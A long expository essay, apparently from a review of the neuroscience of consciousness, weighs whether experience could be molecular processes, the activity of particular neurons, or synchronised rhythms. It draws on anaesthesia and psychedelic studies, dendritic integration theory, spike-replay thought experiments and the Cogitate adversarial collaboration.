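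People also dream under other anaesthetics. In the same study, volunteers often reported experiences after periods of low brain metabolism, which drugs other than ketamine produce. In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) found 157 studies of such dreams, with 87,866 participants, though the proportion who recalled dreams varied widely. An unresponsive patient or mouse may therefore still be having experiences.

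Psychedelics alter experience without abolishing it, and people can describe the effects. The body turns psilocybin into psilocin, which is chemically similar to serotonin and activates serotonin 2A receptors, among others. In a 1998 experiment in Zurich, volunteers took either a placebo or ketanserin, which blocks 2A receptors, before taking psilocybin. They then rated changes in mood, perception and sense of self. A 20 mg dose of ketanserin reduced the ratings by about 50 to 70 per cent, and 40 mg prevented the effects completely in four of five people. In a second group of ten, 40 mg reduced the ratings by 87 to 96 per cent. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, didn't prevent the hallucinations and worsened the anxious loss of self.

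*Trip killers* (2026) reviews similar results for LSD and mescaline. Ketanserin can also cut short an experience that has already begun. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, when volunteers took it an hour after LSD, the effects lasted 3.5 hours on average instead of 8.5.

These results are strong evidence about causation in humans who could report what they were experiencing. But ketanserin alone didn't change the Zurich volunteers' ratings. They stayed awake and could describe their experience while many of their serotonin 2A receptors were blocked, so being conscious probably isn't the activation of those receptors. The distinctive character of a psychedelic experience might still be that activation. Or the receptors might only trigger unusual activity in the cortex, and the hallucination might be that activity.

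### Do microtubules matter?

Two experiments on anaesthetised rodents bear on Orch OR. The first, *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (Li and colleagues, 2018), compared four isotopes of xenon, which have almost identical chemistry but different nuclei. Two, xenon-129 and xenon-131, have nuclear spin, a quantum property, and the other two have none. The researchers divided eighty mice into four groups and gave each group one isotope with 0.5% isoflurane. They estimated the concentration of xenon at which half the mice would lose their righting reflex. It was 15% and 16% for the isotopes without spin, and 22% and 23% for those with it. Li and colleagues suggested that xenon with spin might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anaesthetic effect.

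They also calculated how much xenon the mice would need without isoflurane. The result for xenon-129 was 105%, which must be an extrapolation because that concentration is impossible at normal air pressure.

*Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require quantum processes in consciousness. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they have left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use one form of each. Such molecules can filter electrons by spin, and a nucleus with spin can interact with the electrons around it. In Wang and Ozturk's model, xenon has to cross a chiral boundary to reach its target. For atoms in one spin state, the rate of entry rises by a factor α and the rate of exit falls by the same factor. For atoms in the opposite state, the changes are reversed, and for xenon without spin,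 neither rate changes. The model reproduces the reported difference in potency with spin affecting only how xenon reaches its target.

*Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* instead proposes that nuclear spin alters a chemical reaction involving pairs of electrons. Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such pairs at the sites where anaesthetics bind. They also point out that all the explanations, including theirs, depend on other researchers reproducing the original result. Even if they do, the isotope effect isn't evidence for microtubules in particular, since xenon's best-known target is the NMDA receptor.

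Khan, Huang and colleagues tested the role of microtubules more directly in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and can enter the brain. If isoflurane works partly by disturbing microtubules, the drug should make the rats harder to anaesthetise. The researchers repeatedly exposed each rat to 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex. After treatment, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and the time increased in seven of the eight. The people timing them didn't know which injections contained the drug.

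However, every rat had its untreated sessions first, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. On their most cautious assumptions, Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for 40 of the 69 seconds, although this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, almost all of which is within 40 seconds. Four rats given repeated sessions without epothilone also slowed by 69 seconds, though over about ten weeks. A control group on the same schedule as the treated rats would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

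Later work has strengthened the case that the effect is real. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, notes that other researchers have broadly replicated the finding with different drugs that act on microtubules. But microtubules also carry materials around the neuron. Khan and colleagues accept that anaesthetics could disrupt this transport, which might impair synapses and reduce neural activity without involving a quantum state. They think this explanation is less likely, because other proteins seem to account for isoflurane's effects on synapses.

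The review proposes a more demanding test. If Orch OR is right, anaesthetics should weaken quantum signals in microtubules in proportion to the dose, and more potent anaesthetics should weaken them more. So far, only computer models have shown the expected relation to potency. Even after a positive result, experience could still be the firing of neurons, with quantum effects in microtubules merely influencing when they fire.

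### Could different drugs share a later molecular step?

Anaesthetics have many initial targets. Propofol strengthens GABA-A receptors, ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, and isoflurane affects many proteins. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reported another target, a channel that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. The researchers changed one amino acid in this channel so that isoflurane could no longer activate it. Mice with this mutation developed and slept normally but were resistant to isoflurane.

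Even if these drugs end experience by acting on different molecules, experience could still be one molecular process that depends on all of them, because a single process can usually be stopped in several ways. A car stops if it runs out of petrol or if its ignition fails, but this doesn't show that its engine can run on several different principles. So the drugs' different targets don't show that what they have in common lies at a higher level than molecules, perhaps in the way they disrupt communication between brain areas.

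Flohr calls the inhibition of NMDA-dependent binding the "final common pathway" of anaesthesia, and explains the effects of drugs with other targets as indirect effects on the NMDA synapse. Defenders of Orch OR make the same kind of claim about microtubules. They cite the Meyer–Overton correlation, the finding that anaesthetics are generally more potent the better they dissolve in olive oil. This suggests that chemically varied drugs might act at one kind of site. Wang and Ozturk note that the correlation has many exceptions, and they report the general view that different classes of anaesthetic work through different mechanisms and converge at the network level.

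Researchers could test a proposed common step by measuring it under many drugs. The step should fail whenever experience stops and continue whenever experience continues, including in dreams under anaesthesia. Nobody has yet shown this for NMDA-dependent binding or for quantum states in microtubules. Even if a molecular step passed this test, neural activity that depends on it might pass too, and the drug experiments would not show which of the two was the experience. Mashour (2014), in *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness*, raises the possibility that a higher-level explanation could be causally sufficient even if certain molecular events are critical. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* (2025) suggests that these two drugs' known actions on receptors don't entirely explain how they alter consciousness, which is one reason to study their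 effects on whole neurons and their branches.

### What another system would need

If an experience were NMDA-receptor activity, another system would need such receptors to have it, along with glutamate to bind to them, calcium to flow through them and cells connected in the right way. A computer simulation of this contains no calcium, so it would not have the experience. A device that used real transmitters would have some of the chemistry but could still lack the receptors. If being awake were one of Hobson's neurochemical states, a system would need the same transmitters in similar proportions to be awake.

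Orch OR depends less on biological materials than its focus on microtubules suggests, because Penrose's collapse can happen in any matter. Wiest and Puniani hold that this collapse produces "proto-conscious" events in non-living things, and that organisms evolved structures to combine such events into experiences like ours. An ordinary digital chip would lack the organised quantum state whatever program it ran, but some other artificial device might have it without containing tubulin.

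A theorist who requires particular molecules also has to say how much those molecules can vary. The mutant mice had GABA-A receptors that differed from the normal kind by one amino acid, and nobody supposes that this made them unconscious. For the NMDA receptor, the theorist could accept any protein that opens when two neurons are active together and lets in calcium. But this defines the protein mainly by its function, and if function is what matters, it is unclear why the channel must be a protein or the ion must be calcium. The drug experiments can't provide a reason, because every animal and person in them had both protein channels and calcium.

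## Could experience be the activity of particular neurons?

Receptors and channels affect the brain in large part by changing when neurons fire. A theorist who can't say why one particular protein should matter might therefore identify experience with the firing itself. On this view, the molecules could differ without changing the experience, as long as the cells behaved the same way.

### Spikes, smaller signals and dendrites

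A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. If enough excitatory signals arrive close together, the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, or action potential. The spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon to other cells. One neuron's spikes are all much the same size, but their number and timing vary.

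Smaller voltage changes, known as subthreshold potentials, fade as they spread. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* reports that a signal arriving alone on a dendrite produced little or no detectable change at the cell body. Dendrites can also produce spikes. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, describes evidence that dendrites store information separately from the rest of the cell. So "the activity of a neuron" could mean its output, the smaller potentials that contribute to it, or events in its dendrites.

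There are also three ways to specify which neural activity is the experience. Seeing a horizontal line might be the firing of certain cells, such as those in a visual area that respond to horizontal lines. It might be the firing of cells of a certain type, wherever they are in the cortex. Or it might be a pattern of spikes, whatever produces them.

### Cells that follow the percept

Researchers looking for neurons linked to experience have relied heavily on binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (Hohwy, 2007) suggests trying this by looking through a rolled-up sheet of paper with one eye and at the back of a hand with the other. The pictures stay the same while the experience changes, so a cell whose firing changes with the experience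 can't simply be responding to the pictures.

Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues recorded from single cells in monkeys during rivalry, in studies including Logothetis and Schall (1989), Leopold and Logothetis (1996) and Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997). As Chalmers explains, the monkeys first learned to press a different bar for each image. The researchers identified which image each cell preferred, then showed one image to each eye and recorded the cell while the monkey's presses indicated what it was seeing. In V1, most cells seemed to respond to the images shown regardless of what the monkey reported, and many cells that preferred the unreported image kept firing. Further into the visual system, the cells' firing matched the reports more closely. In inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, almost all the relevant cells that preferred the reported image fired, and almost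 none of those that preferred the other image did. These cells switched when the monkey changed its report.

Chalmers infers that the correlate of the contents of visual experience is probably not in V1, although a small subset of V1 cells might be an exception. He adds that when two colours alternate fast enough, the responses of V1 cells alternate with them even though the viewer sees a single fused colour.

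Surgeons implant electrodes in human brains only for medical reasons, so most evidence from people comes from imaging rather than single-cell recordings. Hohwy cites a rivalry study in which a "face area" of the cortex became active when people saw a face and a "place area" when they saw a house. Imaging has also found activity that changes with the percept in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, whereas the single-cell studies found little such activity even in V1. One possible reason is that imaging tracks blood flow, which can rise with incoming signals that never make a cell fire. If so, whether activity in an early visual area follows experience depends on whether "activity" means spikes or subthreshold potentials.

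Activity in the face area may not be enough for someone to experience seeing a face. After damage to the right parietal lobe, some people have unilateral neglect and are unaware of things on their left. Hohwy notes that the face area may still respond to a face on that side, though the patient doesn't report seeing one. The response may be too weak to produce an experience, or the patient may have an experience but be unable to report it. If neither explanation is correct, seeing a face requires more than activity in the face area.

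A cell is called "horizontal" because it responds to horizontal lines, and it does so because of the other cells that feed into it. Its spikes are the same kind of event as those of a "vertical" cell. So if seeing a horizontal line differs from seeing a vertical one only in which cells fire, the difference lies in how those cells are connected. The experience can't be tied to individual cells either, because two people have no cells in common. They can have the same kind of experience only if it goes with a kind of cell.

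### A pyramidal cell with two inputs

Dendritic integration theory, the most detailed account of one such kind of cell, is based on layer 5 pyramidal cells (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020, *Dendritic Integration Theory*). These cells have bodies in the fifth of the cortex's six layers and dendrites that extend through all six.

These cells combine two streams of input. Basal dendrites, near the cell body, mainly collect sensory signals that arrive through the thalamus or lower cortical areas. A long apical dendrite runs towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of branches. The tuft receives signals from higher cortical areas and from parts of the thalamus that project widely across the cortex. Proponents of the theory think these signals supply context, such as what the animal expects.

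When something faintly brushes a mouse's whisker, the touch signal reaches the basal dendrites, and the cell may fire a few separate spikes. If the tuft receives input at about the same time, the apical dendrite can produce a calcium spike, which lasts much longer than an ordinary spike and makes the cell body fire a rapid burst. In simulations described in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, touch alone failed to trigger calcium spikes in 97 per cent of about 8.5 million trials.

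The upper part of the cell can drive the lower part only while input from the thalamus keeps the two coupled. When they are coupled, the burst travels to the thalamus, which sends signals back to the tufts of the same cells and of many others. According to the theory, the mouse consciously feels the touch when activity goes round this loop. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) therefore predicts that any processing without layer 5 pyramidal cells is unconscious, including everything computed within the cerebellum.

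Bachmann and colleagues use the loop to explain backward masking, in which a second image shown 50 to 70 milliseconds after the first can keep people from seeing the first at all. The first image starts the loop, but the second has reached the cortex by the time activity returns from the thalamus, so the returning activity helps people see the second image instead.

### Dendrites and detection in mice

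Naoya Takahashi and colleagues tested whether these dendrites affect perception in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016). They trained mice to lick when they detected a slight movement of a whisker, and measured calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the cortical area for touch. When the movement was barely detectable, the dendritic signal predicted whether the mouse would respond. Using light to excite the dendrites, in cells genetically modified to respond to it, lowered the mice's detection threshold, and inhibiting the dendrites with a drug raised it. Whyte, Müller and colleagues add in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025) that inhibiting the connected part of the thalamus also raised the threshold.

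The light also made the mice lick more often when nothing had touched them. Bachmann and colleagues take this to mean that the mice felt an illusory touch. But a mouse that had only become more willing to lick would also have more hits and more false alarms, so we can't tell from the licking whether the mice felt a touch.

A similar doubt applies to an experiment by Murayama and Larkum (2009), who blew puffs of air at the hind limbs of rodents. The dendritic response was four times as strong in quietly awake animals as in anaesthetised ones, and fourteen times as strong when the animal moved its limb. Aru and colleagues suggest that the animals that moved were the ones that felt the puff. But moving a limb also sends signals to the touch cortex, which could account for some of the increase.

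In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum investigated how anaesthetics can remove consciousness while cortical neurons keep firing and sensory signals still reach the cortex. When they used light to excite the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in awake mice, the cell bodies fired strongly. Three different anaesthetics blocked this effect, according to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. Blocking certain glutamate and acetylcholine receptors also uncoupled the dendrites from the cell body, so these receptors appear to act as switches for a process that involves the whole neuron.

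Silencing one nucleus of the thalamus also uncoupled the cells in awake mice. Those mice were presumably still conscious, so local uncoupling doesn't end all experience. The theory's proponents hold only that uncoupling enough cells would end it.

Being conscious can't just be the firing of layer 5 cells, because they remain active under anaesthesia. *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (Bharioke, Munz and colleagues, 2022) found that these cells synchronised with one another under various anaesthetics, and that no other cortical cell type did. This suggests that the cell type is important. To turn dendritic integration theory into an identity theory, someone would have to say that experience is firing in these cells while their two parts are coupled.

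### Sleep, rivalry and recent tests

Dreams offer a way to test this identity without drugs. If it holds, the apical dendrites and the cell body should stay coupled in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid. Seignette (2026) reports in *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states* that, in the touch cortex of mice, calcium activity in the apical dendrites fell significantly during REM sleep, while the cell bodies fired as much as before or more.

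This result is especially awkward for the theory because Bachmann and colleagues had cited a proposal that apical input generates dreams with only a minor contribution from the basal dendrites. Defenders of the theory could reply that the touch cortex may contribute little to dreams, or that the remaining dendritic activity is enough. Nobody knows what mice experience in REM sleep. Recordings from visual areas would be a fairer test, since human dreams are often visual.

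Even in awake animals, it is hard to separate the dendrite's contribution from the cell body's. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* (Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort, 2019) found that calcium signals in the dendritic tuft were closely coupled to signals in the cell body in the visual cortex of awake mice. If the two are usually active together, experience could correspond to the calcium spike, the burst or the combination.

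Whyte and colleagues built a computer model of the loop between layer 5 and the thalamus. It reproduced the mice's detection thresholds and the effects of the interventions. With the same settings, it also produced rivalry. Two groups of simulated cells, each driven by a different image, took turns firing in bursts and silencing each other. Whyte and colleagues counted an image as perceived when its group fired at least 5 spikes per second faster than its competitor for more than a quarter of a second. The model therefore shows that the circuit could produce the behaviour, but it can't test the link between firing and awareness, which Whyte and colleagues assumed.

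There is still little evidence from human circuits. *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* (2025) says that researchers lack even a basic understanding of these mechanisms in people, but argues that new recording and imaging methods could now make tests possible. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* modelled a brain signal that accompanies hearing a sound and found it consistent with the theory. This is weaker support than an intervention would give.

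### Would the same spikes be enough?

If experience is a pattern of spikes, it shouldn't matter what causes them. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) examines this idea with a thought experiment adapted from a 1981 story by Arnold Zuboff. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in her brain. The machine then plays the recording back through electrodes that force each neuron to fire exactly as it did before. Her finger presses the button again, but this time no neuron influences when another fires.

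Anyone who thinks she still sees green has to consider two further steps. First, the experimenters block all the synapses in her brain. The spikes don't change, because the electrodes were already controlling them. Then the experimenters cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive elsewhere and play the recording to both parts. They could go on dividing the brain until its neurons were far apart, each still firing as recorded. If the pattern of spikes is the experience, the experience of green would still occur.

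Most people will want to say that the experience ends at some step, but each choice of step adds a requirement for experience. If the experience ends when the playback begins, neurons must cause one another's spikes. If it ends when the synapses are blocked, something that happens at synapses matters as well as the spikes. If it ends only when the tissue is moved, the arrangement of the cells in space matters, as it would if experience were an electromagnetic field. Gidon and colleagues, who include two of the main proponents of dendritic integration theory, admit that the theory doesn't settle when the experience ends. It leaves open whether the apical dendrite matters in itself or only because of the spikes it helps to produce.

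They also argue against dismissing the replay, because playing back the recorded activity of a heart's cells would make the heart pump blood, and a brain may be no different. The comparison has limits, though, because scattered heart cells would pump nothing, however accurately they repeated their contractions.

Requiring neurons to affect one another leads to a different puzzle. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of five neurons in which green light made all five fire and red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and attached a device that would inject current only if a neuron departed from the recording. When they showed the network green light again, the neurons fired as before and the device injected no current. Had the light been red, however, the device would have forced the neurons to repeat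 their response to green. If experience depends on how a network would respond to other inputs, attaching the idle device could change or end the experience without changing anything that happens in the neurons.

An identity theorist can avoid this result by requiring only that neurons actually cause one another's spikes. They still do so with the idle device attached, but not under full playback. Experience is then a property of the network rather than of individual cells, because whether a cell's spikes contribute to it depends on what caused them. The theorist then has to say which parts of the brain belong to the network and which only supply it with signals.

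Larger visual implants might eventually provide some evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see flashes and colours. Gidon and colleagues point out that if neurons must influence one another, an implant that controlled too many of them could weaken vision instead of improving it.

### What counts as a neuron?

The claim that experience is the activity of particular neurons can also be more or less specific, depending on what counts as a neuron. "Neuron" can mean living nerve tissue with its membranes and ion channels, a type of cell that anatomists recognise by its shape and position, or anything that does a certain job, such as firing a burst when two kinds of input coincide. These definitions have different implications for which other systems could have experience, as the table shows for dendritic integration theory.

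| What "neuron" refers to | What experience requires | Could an octopus have it? | Could an artificial unit have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material | Living nerve cells, suitably connected | Yes | No |
| A cell type | Layer 5 pyramidal cells, suitably connected | No, because it has no cortex | No |
| A job | Suitably connected units that fire in bursts when two kinds of input coincide | Only if some of its cells do this | Possibly |

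The cell type is the finest-grained of the three, since layer 5 pyramidal cells are living tissue and also do the job. Neither the material nor the job is finer-grained than the other, because living cells may do other jobs and something other than a living cell might do this one. So calling experience "neuronal" doesn't give it a definite place between molecules and computation.

Neuroscientists' categories of neurons mix anatomy with function. In *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) divided layer 5 pyramidal cells into those that send signals to other cortical areas and those that send them to structures below the cortex. The link between dendritic activity and detection held mainly for the cells that send signals below the cortex. These cells differ from their neighbours in where their axons go, so a theorist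 who ties experience to them also ties it to part of their role in the network.

Someone who thinks experience requires a particular type of neuron has to accept that octopuses feel no pain, which was Putnam's objection to identity theory. Requiring only the material that neurons are made of avoids this problem, but every nerve cell in the spinal cord and cerebellum meets that requirement, so the theorist has to use the connections between cells to explain which activity is experience. If the requirement is only that cells do a certain job, octopuses can qualify if they have suitable cells, but the theorist then needs a reason to exclude anything else that does the same job.

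### What experimenters can control

An identity theorist might still defend neurons as the right level at which to identify experience, because neuroscientists can control them so precisely. A drug reaches every cell that has the right receptor, whereas a beam of light can excite the apical dendrites of one cell type in one area. Hohwy uses a barometer to show why such control matters. Its reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, while a change in air pressure does. Takahashi's team found that dendritic activity rose and fell with detection, and when they changed that activity, the mice's responses changed too.

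This is good evidence that the cells are part of the process that leads to perception. But, like the receptors in the drug experiments, they might only switch on the experience without being part of it. Even precise control over cells can also change more than a cellular property. The light that excited the mice's dendrites opened channel proteins that let in ions, which altered the cells' voltage and firing and the electric field around them. Any of these could have caused the change in the mice's behaviour.

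## Could experience be rhythmic, synchronised activity?

Large groups of neurons often fire in step, and an experience might be the resulting rhythm, regardless of which cells fire in each cycle. Anything that changes how much neurons fire can also change whether they fire in step.

### Phase and phase locking

An oscillation is a repeated rise and fall, and its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Neuroscientists sort brain rhythms into bands, from delta (below 4 Hz) through theta, alpha and beta to gamma (roughly 30 to 100 Hz). *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 1990) reproduces a recording from a cat's V1 as a bar of light moved across its view. The voltage in the tissue oscillated at 35 to 45 Hz, and nearby neurons fired mostly when the voltage was near its lowest point.

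Phase is how far a signal has got through its current cycle, expressed as an angle, so that half a cycle is 180°. Two signals are synchronised, or phase-locked, if the difference between their phases stays steady. They don't have to peak at the same moment, and one can be much stronger than the other. Researchers often measure this with the phase-locking value:

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ1 − φ2))|

Here φ1 and φ2 are the phases of the two signals at a chosen moment in a trial, such as 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, and N is the number of trials. The term exp(i(φ1 − φ2)) can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 whose angle is the phase difference. The PLV is the length of the average of these arrows across all trials.

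| Phase differences on four trials | What happens to the arrows | PLV |
|---|---|---|
| 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | All point the same way | 1 |
| 80°, 100°, 80°, 100° | Nearly all the length survives | 0.98 |
| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | They partly cancel | 0.71 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | They cancel completely | 0 |

With only a few trials, the PLV can be high by chance. Four random phase differences give an average PLV of about 0.45. *Frequency-specific coupling in fronto-parieto-occipital cortical circuits underlie active tactile discrimination* describes a way to estimate the chance level by shuffling the trials of one signal 100 times and recalculating the PLV. A high PLV also doesn't prove that two brain areas are affecting each other. If a picture sets off a response in both areas with the same delays on every trial, their phase difference will be steady even if no signal passes between them.

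### From the binding problem to 40 Hz

Crick and Koch wanted to solve what neuroscientists call the binding problem. When a friend is talking to you, neurons in one visual area respond to the movement of her face, neurons in another to its colour, and neurons in the auditory cortex to her words, yet you experience one person. There are too many possible combinations of features for the brain to keep a separate cell for each. If a red car drives left while a green van drives right, the cells for red, green, left and right are all active, so something has to mark which colour goes with which movement.

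The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg had suggested that cells responding to the same object fire at the same time. The cells for "red" and "left" could then fire together, and those for "green" and "right" could fire together at a different time. Recordings from Wolf Singer's laboratory in Frankfurt seemed to show this. Gray, König and Engel (1989) reported in *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization* that some neurons in the cat's visual cortex oscillated together. Crick and Koch describe two neurons about 7 millimetres apart that were strongly synchronised, at about 50 Hz, when a single bar moved across the parts of the scene to which they responded. The synchrony was weaker when two shorter bars moved there separately, so it appeared to depend on whether the cells were responding to one object.

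Crick and Koch proposed that attention selects an object and makes the relevant neurons oscillate together, usually at 40 to 70 Hz, and that this oscillation puts the object into working memory. Spikes that arrive together affect a receiving cell more than the same number spread out in time, which would help the synchronised group influence the rest of the brain. Their proposal, which became known as the 40 Hz hypothesis, was the first explicit link between binding and a theory of consciousness, according to *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999).

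The hypothesis was about a correlate of consciousness, and two of its details make it hard to turn into the claim that experience is synchronised activity. Crick and Koch thought that the oscillations only joined existing information together and added no other information. If so, the rhythm alone can't be what makes seeing a red car different from seeing a green van. They also tentatively suggested a "fleeting awareness" of what lies outside the focus of attention, which wouldn't need this kind of binding. If fleeting awareness is a kind of experience, some experience occurs without 40 Hz synchrony. In *A framework for consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2003), they no longer thought that synchronised firing was sufficient for consciousness.

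### Does synchrony follow what people see?

Binocular rivalry provided some of the best early evidence for the hypothesis. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* cites an experiment, published in 1997 by Pascal Fries, Singer and others, in which gamma synchrony in a cat's visual cortex indicated which of two conflicting images the cat perceived. The cells' firing rates did not change with the percept. Similarly, most V1 cells in Logothetis's monkeys kept responding to the image that the animal did not report. Synchrony might therefore change with experience even in areas where firing rates do not.

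In people, researchers mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. Rodriguez and colleagues (1999) showed ten people high-contrast pictures that look like faces when upright and like meaningless blotches when upside down, as the blog post *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006) explains. About 200 milliseconds after a recognisable face appeared, distant parts of the brain synchronised at around 40 Hz, but not after an inverted one. Their phases then scattered, and they synchronised again as people moved to respond. A figure in *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* summarises results of this kind.

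The second period shows that gamma synchrony also accompanies things other than seeing a face. The difference between upright and inverted pictures depends on how researchers record and analyse the EEG, and it disappears with some settings. Someone looking at an inverted picture still sees blotches, so the comparison is between two experiences and can't show how having an experience differs from having none.

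In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni and colleagues (2007) flashed words between patterns that made some of the words invisible. Visible and invisible words produced similar increases in local gamma activity, but only visible words produced brief gamma synchrony between distant sites. For an identity theorist, this is evidence that experience is long-distance synchrony rather than local gamma activity.

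*Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports a similar contrast for touch, with gamma synchrony falling below its resting level when people failed to detect a stimulus. But the people who felt the touch also reported it, so the extra synchrony on those trials may have been part of deciding and responding. In *To Perceive or Not Perceive*, Castelhano, Rebola and colleagues (2013) found that gamma activity rose well before people pressed a button to report recognising an object in a moving picture. The button press is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though the rise could still come from the brain identifying the object rather than from the experience of seeing it.

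### Gamma without awareness, and awareness without gamma

In *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception*, Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), including Singer and Melloni, separated recognition from the sensory signal. They recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients who were looking at degraded pictures. The patients recognised a picture more often if it was clearer or if they had seen an intact version beforehand. Clearer pictures increased the gamma response in visual areas, but seeing the intact version beforehand did not.

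Attention and task demands also produce gamma activity. In *Gamma Band Activity and the P3 Reflect Post-Perceptual Processes, Not Visual Awareness*, Pitts and colleagues (2014) used shapes that people often fail to notice while busy with something else. The gamma response was missing when people were aware of the shapes but didn't need them for their task, and it appeared when the shapes became relevant. A theory by Fries would explain such results. As Hunt and Schooler (2019) describe it in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, neurons are more excitable at some points in their cycle than at others, so a group of neurons responds best to signals that arrive in step with its own rhythm. Gamma synchrony would then be how the brain passes on whatever it is attending to.

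Conversely, synchrony can occur without consciousness under anaesthesia. The cats in most of the early recordings were lightly anaesthetised, and nobody knew whether they were aware of the bars. Crick and Koch thought such animals might be partly conscious, and noted that alert cats had similar oscillations. But Imas and colleagues (2005) found that inhaled anaesthetics strengthened the gamma response to flashes in the visual cortex of rats. Bharioke and colleagues found that layer 5 cells synchronise under several anaesthetics, so synchronised firing more generally can also increase as consciousness is lost.

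Most of these results concern the strength of gamma activity in one place. An identity theorist can instead identify experience with gamma synchrony between areas, as Melloni's word experiment suggests. *Rhythms of Consciousness* proposes a theory of this kind, in which the neural populations that belong to a large gamma-synchronous group at a given moment determine what someone is conscious of. Such groups form and dissolve at a theta rhythm, which allows one new experience per cycle. This might explain the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears 180 to 500 milliseconds after the first. They do worst at a gap of about 225 milliseconds, which is one cycle at 4.4 Hz.

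### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of synchrony between brain areas was part of an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agreed in advance on the experiments and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, tested 256 people with three methods. Functional MRI, used on 120 participants, tracks blood flow throughout the brain but is too slow to measure a gamma rhythm. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used on 102, measures magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

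Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. The main analyses used pictures from categories that were irrelevant to the task at the time, to limit the effects of attention and of reporting what was seen.

Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. Its supporters expected the areas that respond to faces or objects to stay synchronised in the gamma band with V1 and V2, the first two visual areas, for as long as the picture was visible. They reasoned that we see a face together with its contours and its location, so the neurons responsible for each must affect one another throughout the experience.

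Ferrante and colleagues used a measure of phase synchrony related to the PLV. Both the electrode and MEG data showed synchrony that depended on what people saw, but it came early and was at 2 to 25 Hz, below the gamma band. In the electrode data it lasted less than 0.75 seconds. Most of it could have arisen because the areas responded to the picture with fixed delays, which raises phase measures even if the areas don't communicate. Using a second measure, based on whether the strength of activity rose and fell together, they did find gamma-band connections between object-selective sites and the early visual areas, but these were also brief.

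Some neural activity did last as long as the pictures. Of 657 electrodes in posterior areas, 25 recorded activity between 70 and 150 Hz that continued until the picture disappeared. Activity at these frequencies correlates with the amount of local spiking and needn't be a shared rhythm. If seeing a face for 1.5 seconds were gamma synchrony between the face area and V1, the synchrony should also have lasted 1.5 seconds. Sustained firing at a few sites fits the duration of the experience better than synchrony does.

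The strength of the evidence that sustained gamma synchrony was absent differed between the electrode and MEG recordings. The consortium calculated how many times better the data fitted "no synchrony" than "synchrony". This ratio was above 3 for MEG, but for the electrodes it ranged from 1.15, which is almost neutral, to 4.9. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

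Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the shortage of electrodes. They also objected that the analysis included sites that weren't active throughout the picture, and suggested that tiny eye movements might have shifted the image onto different V1 cells. They added that the relevant synchrony might be at lower frequencies, where the consortium did find some. The point about electrodes is reasonable. The one about lower frequencies is weaker, because the synchrony there also ended too early.

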